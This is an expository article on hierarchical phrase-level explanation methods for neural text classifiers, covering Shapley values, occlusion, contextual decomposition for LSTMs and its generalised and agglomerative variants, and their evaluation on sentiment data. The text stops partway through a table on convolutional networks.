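# Hierarchical phrase-level explanations of text classifiers

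## Why scores for single words do not explain a prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and people cannot tell why a network made a prediction by reading its parameters. Researchers therefore compute explanations afterwards. The most common kind gives each word a number for how much it moved the classifier towards its answer. A hierarchical explanation also gives numbers to groups of words and arranges them in a tree, with single words as the leaves, phrases above them and the whole text at the root. The number on each node, called its phrase score, measures how much that group of words pushes the classifier towards or away from a class.

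Most work on these trees concerns sentiment, where it is easy to see why they are useful. "Good" is praise, while "not good" is a complaint that neither word expresses on its own.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier gives each class an unbounded score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Going from 2 to 4 changes the probability much less than going from 0 to 2, so many explanation methods work on logits, where a word's effect doesn't shrink just because the classifier was already confident.

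Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. At each word, gates (numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the summary) set how much of the old content stays and how much of the new word enters. The LSTM computes its logits from the summary after the last word. A transformer processes all the words at once. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of the other words' vectors to each word's vector. BERT, the transformer used in much of the later work, computes its logits from the vector of a special marker added to the text. In both designs the contributions of different words multiply one another, so there is no particular reason to expect their effects to add up.

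To measure those effects, most methods remove words and record how the output changes. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are kept and the rest are masked. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the logit of the positive class as the output. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) also subtracts the output for a baseline input, so that the empty set has value 0. In either case, v(S) depends on what replaces the masked words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between explanation methods to this choice and warns that masked inputs can be unlike any real data. If most of the words in a review are masked, the classifier's output may partly reflect how unusual the input is.

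### "Not very good"

A three-word phrase is enough to show the problem. The values below are made up. They can be read as the positive logit minus the negative logit, so "very good" alone comes out 95% positive and the full phrase 18% positive. The last column gives the result that the next few paragraphs reach.

| Words kept | v(S) | Sum of the words' Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
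| not | −1 | −2.67 |
| very | 0 | 0.33 |
| good | 2 | 0.83 |
| not very | −1 | −2.33 |
| very good | 3 | 1.17 |
| not … good | −2 | −1.83 |
| not very good | −1.5 | −1.5 |

An additive attribution method scores single words and takes a phrase's score to be the sum of its words' scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, formally defined such an explanation as a linear function, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the word's score. They showed that six existing methods had this form, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. They also proved that, once the value function is fixed, only one set of scores meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a missing word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall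 if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

That one set is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is its average marginal effect on the output over all orders in which the words could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. Three words have six orders.

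| Order of adding | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| very, good, not | −4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **−2.67** | **0.33** | **0.83** |

The averages sum to −1.5, the output for the full phrase, as the theorem requires, but they explain the phrase poorly. The scores for "very" and "good" add up to 1.17, while the classifier's output for "very good" alone is 3, the highest value in the table. A reader who saw only the word scores would learn that "good" is mildly positive and "not" is strongly negative, but not that the classifier treats "very good" as strongly positive.

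Better word scores would not help. To match the outputs for single words, an additive explanation has to score them −1, 0 and 2. These scores sum to +1, but the classifier's output for the full phrase is negative. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result applies only to additive explanations, and none of them fits this table.

Word scores lose the interactions between words. In its simplest form, an interaction score is the score of a combined group minus the scores of its parts. For "very" and "good" it is 3 − 0 − 2 = +1, so the intensifier adds a unit that neither word has alone. For "not" and "good" it is −2 − (−1) − 2 = −3. "Not" and "very" have no interaction, and a further −0.5 appears only when all three words are present. The Shapley value divides each of these amounts evenly among the words involved. The 0.83 for "good" is therefore 2 of its own, plus half of +1, plus half of −3, plus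 a third of −0.5, which mixes the word's own meaning with its share of a negation in one number.

The same problem occurs with tabular data. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley-based scores on eight real tabular datasets. In 45 to 57% of the pairs, the two features acted differently. For instance, one acted on its own and the other only in combination with other features.

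Occlusion, the simpler alternative, scores a word or phrase by masking it and measuring the change in output. For single words, this is called leave-one-out. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to sentiment networks by erasing words and recording the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On "not very good", occlusion gives −4.5 for "not", 0.5 for "very" and −0.5 for "good". The positive word "good" gets a negative score because "not very" (−1) is slightly less negative than the full phrase (−1.5). Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, illustrate the same failure with "not interesting", where occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score.

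### The same failure in real sentences

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, examined the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is strongly positive, in the 93rd percentile of word weights in a simple linear classifier, yet the existing methods scored it as neutral or highly negative in their LSTM. (Their own remedy, contextual decomposition, separates a phrase's contribution from that of its surroundings inside the network.)

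The words in a double negative can receive either positive or negative scores. Kang and colleagues report that word-level methods credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment in "Her acting never fails to impress". Patel and colleagues found that LIME scored both "not" and "bad" as strongly negative in a favourable review containing "it is not a bad movie", although the classifier would have called the review negative if either word were removed. The signs differ because each word has a negative effect of its own and a share of the pair's positive effect, and which effect is larger depends on the sentence and the method.

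Over a whole dataset, interactions between words may matter less than the examples suggest. On two-class film-review sentiment, Murdoch and colleagues got 83.2% accuracy from a logistic regression that simply adds up word weights, against 87.2% from their LSTM, so many sentences can be classified by adding. But an explanation has to account for what the network computes, and the network can reach the same answer as a sum without adding up word weights. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by measuring how well explanations predict a model's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input. Across four tasks, including long film reviews, explanations with interactions did roughly 15 to 25% better than word-by-word ones. The fit of the word-by-word explanations also levelled off as the number of masked samples grew, so more samples would not have closed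 the gap.

### What a method has to decide

A group of words can be scored in more than one way. In the table, "very good" scores 3 on its own, but occluding it from the full phrase gives it a score of −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5. Interaction scores have the same ambiguity. "Very" and "good" interact by +1 in isolation but by only +0.5 when "not" stays in place. Jin and colleagues argue for context independence, the requirement that a phrase's score not change with the words around it, because otherwise we can't tell what combining two phrases added. The argument for measuring a phrase in context is that the explanation concerns one prediction about one text, and that text contains "not". A compromise is to average over contexts, as the Shapley interaction index does.

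A method also needs a merge rule, the criterion for joining groups or splitting them. If it works upwards and joins the neighbours with the strongest interaction, it joins "very" to "good" (+1) before it attaches "not". If it works downwards and cuts where the interaction is weakest, it separates "not very" from "good", because cutting after "very" severs an interaction of −2.5, while cutting after "not" severs one of −3.5. The two rules therefore produce different trees from the same classifier and the same numbers. People can also choose the groups themselves. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interactive tool for this, and participants in their study rated the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods.

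The strongest interaction between two single words in the example is the −3 between "not" and "good", which are not adjacent. Most methods impose a contiguity rule, which requires every group to be an unbroken stretch of text, so they cannot group these two words without including "very". The rule keeps trees readable and the search small. Under the rule, a sentence of n words has n(n+1)/2 possible phrases. For 20 words that is 210, compared with more than a million possible groups without the rule.

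Even 210 scores are too many to read. A tree that joins two groups at a time has 2n − 1 nodes, or 39 for the same sentence, so building the tree also selects what to show. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, draw on the social sciences to argue that an effective explanation picks out one or two causes from a great many. A tree may not pick the right ones, but Butler and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence. In a sample of sentiment and image-captioning inputs, they found that when a large group of features mattered, the groups formed by dropping one member usually mattered too. This nesting is looser than a tree's, however, because their groups may overlap and need not be contiguous.

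### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Checking a phrase score against human opinion requires phrases that people have labelled, and nearly everyone in this field has used the same collection. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built it for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013) from 10,662 excerpts of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, half positive and half negative. A parser split some of the excerpts and produced 11,855 sentences, each with a grammatical tree. The trees contain 215,154 distinct phrases. Three paid annotators rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive, and the researchers grouped the ratings into five classes. The two-class version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

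Annotators for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) saw phrases in random order and outside their sentences, so each label reflects the phrase alone, regardless of any "not" that came before it in the sentence. Most short phrases were labelled neutral, and strong sentiment tended to appear in longer ones. Socher and colleagues also point out that negation does not simply reverse sentiment. For example, "not terrible" is less negative than "terrible", but it does not mean "good".

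### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can agree with those labels and still misdescribe the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier papers often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Suppose a badly trained classifier had v(very good) = 0.5 instead of 3. A faithful tree would put 0.5 on that node, and SST's annotators would disagree with it. A tree that showed 3 would be more plausible but unfaithful.

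Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. The same applies to labels that people supply. By that standard, comparing explanations with SST labels measures plausibility, though a good match is still weak evidence about the model if the classifier handles phrases much as people do. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that coloured maps of word importance assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that fails in "not good".

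Tests of faithfulness use the model's own behaviour instead, usually by deleting the words or phrases an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. These tests are also indirect, because the prediction can change in response to oddities in the masked text. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

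## How contextual decomposition scores a phrase in a recurrent network

Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018, scores a phrase without masking any text, which avoids unnatural inputs. An LSTM processes the full review as usual, and CD retraces the computation word by word. At each step, it splits the network's internal vectors into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from everything else. The output layer then turns the phrase's part at the last word into a phrase score.

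CD has no merge rule. The user picks a phrase and gets a number for it, so building a tree takes a further method.

### Inside the LSTM

An LSTM maintains two vectors as it processes a text, a memory cₜ and a state hₜ that exposes part of the memory to the rest of the network. Both start at zero. For each word t, represented by the vector xₜ, the network computes six quantities.

| Quantity | Equation |
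|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) |
| New content | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) |
| Memory | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ |
| State | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) |

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Each W and V is a matrix of weights, and each b is a bias, a set of constants learned in training and the same for every text. After the last word, T, the logits are W h_T, where W holds the weights of the output layer.

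Words interact through the two products in the memory equation. When the network reads "good" after "not", the state left by "not" affects both the input gate and the new content, which the network multiplies together.

### The precursor: scores for single words

A year before CD, Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the memory to score single words. Their simpler version scores word j by multiplying the change in the memory's tanh when the network reads it, tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁), by the final output gate and the output weights. These scores sum exactly to the logit. But they don't account for later forget gates, which may erase what a word added to the memory, and this led to many false positives.

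Their better version, cell decomposition, unrolls the memory equation into a sum over words:

c_T = Σⱼ (f_T ⊙ … ⊙ fⱼ₊₁) ⊙ iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ.

Each word's score is now the part of its contribution that remains after all the later forget gates have acted. In *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) found that, on a sample question about a film's cast, cell decomposition picked out "it stars" and the actor's name and scored most other words as irrelevant, while the simpler version produced erratic scores.

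To check the scores, Murdoch and Szlam collected phrases whose words consistently scored high and built a crude classifier from them. It searches a review for the phrases in order of strength and returns the class of the first one it finds. With phrases chosen by cell decomposition, this classifier was right on 86.5% of Yelp reviews and 76.2% of SST sentences, compared with 95.3% and 87.3% for the LSTM itself. Phrases chosen by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector, gave only 65.0% and 68.0%. So the word scores capture much of what the LSTM uses. But in one review that the LSTM classified correctly, the reviewer called a film's premise "a great subject for a movie" and then complained that Hollywood had squandered it. The phrase classifier got this review wrong because it matched "is a great".

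Cell decomposition is still an additive attribution. It also attributes the whole product iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ to word j, even though the preceding words helped set both factors, whereas contextual decomposition (CD) splits up that product.

### Splitting the state in two

For a chosen phrase, CD writes the state and the memory as sums:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ.

The β parts come from the phrase alone. The γ parts hold everything that involves any other word, including interactions between the phrase and its surroundings. At the last word, the logits are Wβ_T + Wγ_T, and Wβ_T contains the phrase's score for each class. Murdoch and colleagues plot the difference between the scores for the positive and negative classes.

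Both β parts start at zero and stay there until the phrase begins. While the network reads the phrase, the phrase's words feed into β. After the phrase ends, β continues through the remaining gates, but no more words feed into it. The calculation therefore depends on how much of the new memory is attributed to the phrase at each word.

Suppose for now that each gate can be written as a sum of shares, one for each of its inputs. For the input gate this gives

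iₜ = L(W_i xₜ) + L(V_i βₜ₋₁) + L(V_i γₜ₋₁) + L(b_i),

where L stands for "the share due to". The forget gate and the new content split up in the same way. The share of the current word, xₜ, goes with the phrase if the word is in the phrase and with the rest if it is not. Each gate then has three sources (phrase, rest and bias), and multiplying out the memory equation gives 15 products. The table shows where CD puts each of them.

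| Source of the gate's share | Old memory from phrase | Old memory from rest | New content from phrase | New content from rest | New content from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | β | γ | β | γ | β |
| Rest | γ | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Bias | β | γ | β | γ | γ |

A product counts towards the phrase's part, β, only if it contains nothing from outside the phrase. It may include a bias, but a product of two biases contains nothing from the phrase and goes to γ. Five of the 15 products go to β.

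This example uses made-up numbers to show how the rule handles a negation. It follows one element of the memory as the network reads "good" in "not good", ignoring what the memory already holds. The input gate is 0.3, the sum of 0.2 from "good", −0.4 from "not" and 0.5 from the bias. The new content is 0.6, the sum of 0.9 from "good" and −0.3 from "not", with no bias. The network adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the memory. This amount is the sum of six products, each a gate term times a content term.

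| Share of the gate | × 0.9 ("good") | × −0.3 ("not") |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ("good") | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| −0.4 ("not") | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 (bias) | 0.45 | −0.15 |

CD credits the phrase "good" with 0.18 + 0.45 = 0.63 and the phrase "not" with 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03. The other two products, −0.36 and −0.06, mix the two words, so they count only toward the phrase "not good", which receives all six products, or 0.18. The interaction score is therefore 0.18 − 0.63 + 0.03 = −0.42, the sum of the two mixed products. CD thus shows that, in this step, "not" acts on "good" mainly by closing the gate that lets "good" into the memory.

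### Sharing out tanh and sigmoid

The shares in that example were simply given. In a real network CD has to compute them, and neither tanh nor σ is additive: tanh(y₁ + y₂) isn't tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂). Murdoch and Szlam had got round this by adding the terms one at a time and crediting each with the change it caused. That works for words, which come in an order. The inputs to a gate have no natural order, so CD averages over all the orders in which they could be added. This is the Shapley calculation again, applied to the few inputs of a single gate instead of to all the words of a text. With two inputs, the share of the first is

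L(y₁) = ½ { [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)] }.

Let the phrase contribute y₁ = 2 and the rest y₂ = −1. The total is tanh(1) = 0.76.

| Order of adding | Change due to phrase (y₁ = 2) | Change due to rest (y₂ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| phrase, rest | 0.96 | −0.20 |
| rest, phrase | 1.52 | −0.76 |
| **Average** | **1.24** | **−0.48** |

The two shares sum to 0.76, as they should. The phrase's share is larger than any value tanh can reach because the phrase also gets credit for offsetting the negative contribution from the rest. If the rest contributed +1 instead of −1, the same phrase would get 0.60, so a phrase's score depends on its context even though β supposedly comes from the phrase alone.

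A gate has at most four inputs, which can be ordered in at most 24 ways, so averaging over the orders takes little computation. Murdoch and colleagues got better results, however, when they used only the orders that start with the bias. This also fixes a small problem with the sigmoid. Because σ(0) is 0.5, the changes add up to 0.5 less than the value of the gate. When the bias always comes first, it can be assigned all of σ(b), which includes the missing 0.5.

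The last equation of the LSTM multiplies tanh(cₜ) by the output gate. CD divides tanh(cₜ) into shares but leaves the output gate whole, because dividing it brought no improvement in practice. Every phrase score therefore depends on the final output gate, which all the words of the review help to set.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, found a mean relative error below 0.00001 between the network's real logits and the sum of the two parts. As they point out, this small error doesn't show whether CD has put the right amounts in β and γ. The parts would add up just as well under a different rule for the 15 products.

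One CD score takes about as much computation as one run of the network, according to Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. Scoring all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence therefore takes the equivalent of about 210 runs. A more serious practical limit is that these equations fit only one kind of network, and rules for attention came later. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Contextual Decomposition* describes the method as designed for LSTMs and simple recurrent networks and notes that standard software libraries seldom include it.

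### Tests on words and on opposed phrases

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two sentiment classifiers, the SST model (87.2% accuracy) and a model trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews (4.6% error rate). To limit computation, they explained only a sample of Yelp reviews of up to 40 words. They compared CD with four methods that score words: cell decomposition, leave-one-out, the gradient multiplied by the word's vector, and integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Leave-one-out can mask a whole phrase, but the other three methods scored a phrase by summing the scores of its words.

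| Method | Correlation with word weights, SST | Correlation with word weights, Yelp | Separation of opposed phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

The first two numeric columns show how well each method's scores for single words correlate with the word weights in a logistic regression, which people can interpret directly. CD narrowly came first on SST and came second on Yelp. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reject this kind of test because a linear classifier ignores the order and context of words, while an LSTM can use both. They have a point, because if an LSTM did treat "favorite" differently after "used to be", a faithful score would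 differ from the linear weight and lower the correlation.

In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas the older methods had missed the praise in "favorite". To see whether this held more widely, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp data for phrases of up to five words that were strongly positive or negative but contained a strong part of the opposite sentiment. They measured sentiment with a logistic regression on short word sequences. The older methods gave the positive and negative parts nearly identical score distributions, while CD clearly separated the two.

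The last column covers long phrases and uses human labels. Murdoch and colleagues looked for SST reviews in which a phrase covering between a third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. One reviewer finds it easy to love the actress Robin Tunney, but harder and harder to understand her choices. Only CD scored the first half of that review as positive. Across all such reviews, they compared the scores of positive and negative phrases using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. CD's 0.74 means that, at some cut-off, the percentage of negative phrases scoring below it is 74 points higher than the percentage of positive phrases. Integrated gradients, which had nearly matched CD on single words, gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Cell decomposition tended to score negative phrases higher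 than positive ones.

This is fairly strong evidence that CD scores phrases differently from methods that sum over words, and that its scores agree better with people's. It is weaker evidence that CD describes the LSTM correctly. SST's labels don't account for context, so a method designed to isolate the phrase has an advantage over leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing it. The comparison also left out the simplest way to isolate a phrase, running the LSTM on that phrase alone.

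### Negation

One way to look for negation in a trained network is to compute the interaction between a negating word and the phrase it negates, as with the mixed products in "not good", and check whether its sign is right. Murdoch and colleagues did this using the grammatical trees in SST. They searched the training sentences for phrases of fewer than ten words that divide into two branches, where the first branch has a negating word among its first two words and the second has positive or negative sentiment. Their negating words were "not", "n't", "lacks", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "never", "none", "nowhere" and "remotely". Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted cases where the whole phrase had a clear sentiment and the second branch contained a phrase that did.

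SST's label for the whole phrase sets the direction. "Isn't a bad film" is a positive negation, and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one. For each case they computed

interaction = CD(whole phrase) − CD(negating part) − CD(negated phrase).

A method that recovers negation should give positive values for positive negations and negative values for negative ones.

With CD, the two kinds of negation formed clearly distinct groups. When Murdoch and colleagues plotted them against the interactions in all phrases of fewer than five words, the groups lay towards opposite ends of the range, so negation was among the strongest interactions that CD found in this network. Leave-one-out is the only one of the four other methods that can be compared, since the others are additive and their interactions are always zero. It separated some of the cases, but its two groups overlapped noticeably around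 zero, so it missed many negations. The evidence is a plot of the distributions, without an error rate. The direction of each negation also comes from human labels, so a phrase that the LSTM itself misclassifies counts against the method.

LSTMs sometimes misread negations. Arras and colleagues examined a five-class sentiment LSTM that rated "never a must-see film" as very positive but correctly treated "neither a must-see film" as negative. A faithful explanation of that model would have to show that "never" did not reverse the phrase's sentiment.

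Besides a score, CD produces a vector for each phrase, which is β_T before the output layer is applied. It has as many elements as the network's state (168 in the SST model) and can serve as a summary of how the classifier represents the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors for every word and every two-part interaction in the training and validation data, then found nearest neighbours by the angle between vectors.

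| Word or interaction | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| bad | dull, drag, awful, dreary |
| not bad | never dull, n't drag, never fails |
| entertaining | intelligent, engaging, satisfying, funny |
| not entertaining | not funny, not engaging, never satisfactory |
| very funny | very good, surprisingly sweet, very well-written |

"Dull" and "drag" are neighbours of "bad", while their negations are neighbours of "not bad". The negated phrases are grouped by their combined meaning, and different negating words seem to have much the same effect. These are a handful of chosen examples, described in the paper as anecdotal.

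Saphra and Lopez turned the same subtraction into a general measure of how much two groups of words depend on each other. For groups A and B, they divide the length of the vector β(A and B together) − β(A) − β(B) by the length of β(A and B together). The result has no sign, so it can't distinguish a negation from an intensifier, but it works for any network state and needs no sentiment labels. In an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, the measure was higher for words close together in a sentence. Among pairs the same number of words apart, it was generally higher for those more closely connected grammatically. These results give some independent support to the idea that CD's interactions reflect how the network combines words.

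### Tests with known answers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs on arithmetic tasks for which the correct explanation is known beforehand. Each network read a list of numbers, two of which arrived through a separate input channel, and had to add those two and ignore the others. In a second task, the network had to subtract the later of the two numbers from the earlier one. They trained 50 networks on each task, each with one memory cell, and all of them solved it almost perfectly. A correct explanation gives all the credit to the two relevant numbers. For subtraction, the earlier number's score should have a correlation of +1 with that number, and the later number's score should have a correlation of −1 with that number.

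| Method | Subtraction: correlation with earlier number | Subtraction: correlation with later number | Subtraction: share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| CD | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

All four methods in the table had correlations above 0.999 on addition, but CD failed badly on subtraction. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on order, so the network has to remember which number came first, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were saturated, meaning very close to 0 or 1, and that CD's shares are inaccurate in that range. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method in the table, passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The version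 tested gives no credit to gates.

CD did much better on a sentiment classifier with real text than on the LSTM with a single memory element. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 SST sentences, starting with those a method scored as most favourable to the correct class. They measured the fall in accuracy on a scale where random removal is 0 and the best form of occlusion is 100. CD scored 92, LRP 97 and the gradient method 66. For sentences the classifier got wrong, they removed the words scored as most opposed to the correct class, and CD scored only 36, compared with 49 for LRP.

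CD finds the words that support a prediction about as well as the best alternatives, but is less good at finding the words that oppose it. This experiment tested only single words. The subtraction failure is more worrying for phrases, because negation also depends on word order and, in an LSTM, on gates.

No one seems to have run an equally strict test of CD's interaction scores. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) built a suitable one in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known grammars, then checked whether various interaction scores were highest for the symbols that the grammar links. They left out CD-based methods because, they said, these allow only contiguous groups to interact. The published uses of CD for trees do follow that rule, but the equations don't require it. They require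 only that each word be marked as inside or outside the chosen set, and Saphra and Lopez applied CD to pairs of words with other words between them.

### Changing what counts as the phrase's own

The strict rule for the 15 products understates a phrase's contribution when a lot of text follows the phrase. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 at each later word, with 0.6 coming from the phrase and the bias and 0.3 from the other words. At each step, the network keeps 90% of the phrase's contribution, but CD leaves only 60% in β and moves the other 30% to γ, because that part of the gate's value comes from the other words. After five words, the network still has 59% of the phrase's contribution, while β has 8%.

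Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, met this problem when they applied CD to grammar. Their LSTM was a language model, which predicts the next word, and they wanted to know how it chooses between "greet" and "greets" after "The boys near the car". The form of the verb depends on "boys", but the intervening words determine when the network needs that information, and the strict rule discards whatever passes through their gates. Their generalised contextual decomposition (GCD) lets the researcher decide which products count as the phrase's own. The standard setting moves three cells of the earlier table from γ to β:

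- the rest's share of the forget gate times old memory from the phrase;
- the rest's share of the input gate times new content from the phrase;
- bias times bias, if the current word is in the phrase.

The first two changes follow the LRP principle that, in a product of a gate and a signal, the signal gets the credit. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend this principle by arguing that gates control the flow of information but carry none themselves. They also argue mathematically that a gate is never exactly zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is. An expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero therefore assigns the entire first-order effect to the signal.

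For sentiment, however, this principle can hide the interaction between words. In the "not good" example, GCD would give "good" a score of 0.18 + 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.27 and "not" a score of 0.12 − 0.15 − 0.06 = −0.09. These add up to 0.18, the same as the score for the whole phrase, so the interaction score is zero. Because each product now belongs to exactly one word, the negation appears only as a lower score for "good". GCD is suited to tracing where a prediction came from, but CD's original rule is better for measuring what two words do together.

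Jumelet and colleagues also reversed both of Murdoch's practical choices. They divided the output gate into shares, like the other gates, and averaged over all orders of the inputs. They averaged because the share of a bias that always comes first does not depend on the size of the other inputs and tends to be too large.

They then predicted the verb from β alone, varying which products β included. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for sentences like "The boys near the car greet", where a second noun stands between the subject and the verb.

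| Subject / second noun | Full network | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without bias products | The same, with bias first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular / singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| singular / plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| plural / singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 82.7 |
| plural / plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 | 81.0 |

When the subject is plural, the subject alone is enough to get the verb right every time. The biases alone nearly always produce a singular verb, whatever the subject, so for singular subjects they do almost as well as the full network or better. The singular is the network's default, and only the plural requires evidence from the input. Verb frequency doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text.

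The last two columns show how much the order of the inputs matters. They differ only in whether the bias always comes first, yet the figure for singular subjects goes from about 15% to between 60% and 73%. Jumelet and colleagues discovered this effect after reviewers had read their paper. They recalculated their results, and their conclusions held. Murdoch and colleagues had chosen the order based on what worked better, but that choice changes some scores several-fold.

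Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for pronouns. In sentences with two men, the full network always preferred "he" to "she", and in sentences with two women it did so in only 1.2% of cases. When they used stereotypically male or female occupations instead, such as "doctor" and "nurse", the network preferred "he" in 84.6% of the sentences with two stereotypically female occupations. The network's bias terms alone favoured "he" in every condition. A method that divides the whole output among the words would have to attribute this preference to one of them, whereas GCD can assign it to the bias terms.

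## How agglomerative contextual decomposition builds a tree of phrases

CD can score any phrase, but someone has to choose which phrases to score, and a 20-word sentence has 210. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) automates this choice with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which starts with single words, extends the highest-scoring ones into phrases, and displays each selected phrase with its CD score. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) classifies ACD as bottom-up, in contrast to methods that start with the whole text and split it.

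The 2018 paper also extended CD beyond LSTMs, so that ACD could explain image classifiers as well.

### CD scores in other networks

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small sets of weights over an image or a text, so each unit responds to one patch of pixels or one short run of words. In a CNN, the extended CD splits each layer's output into β and γ, as it does in an LSTM, and passes both parts to the next layer.

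| Layer | What it does | Phrase's part, βᵢ | Everything else, γᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or fully connected | multiplies by weights W and adds a bias b | Wβᵢ₋₁ + s·b | Wγᵢ₋₁ + (1 − s)·b |
| Max-pooling | keeps the largest of several values | β of the value that the real network keeps | γ of the same value |
| ReLU | replaces negative values with zero | ReLU(βᵢ₋₁) | ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁) |

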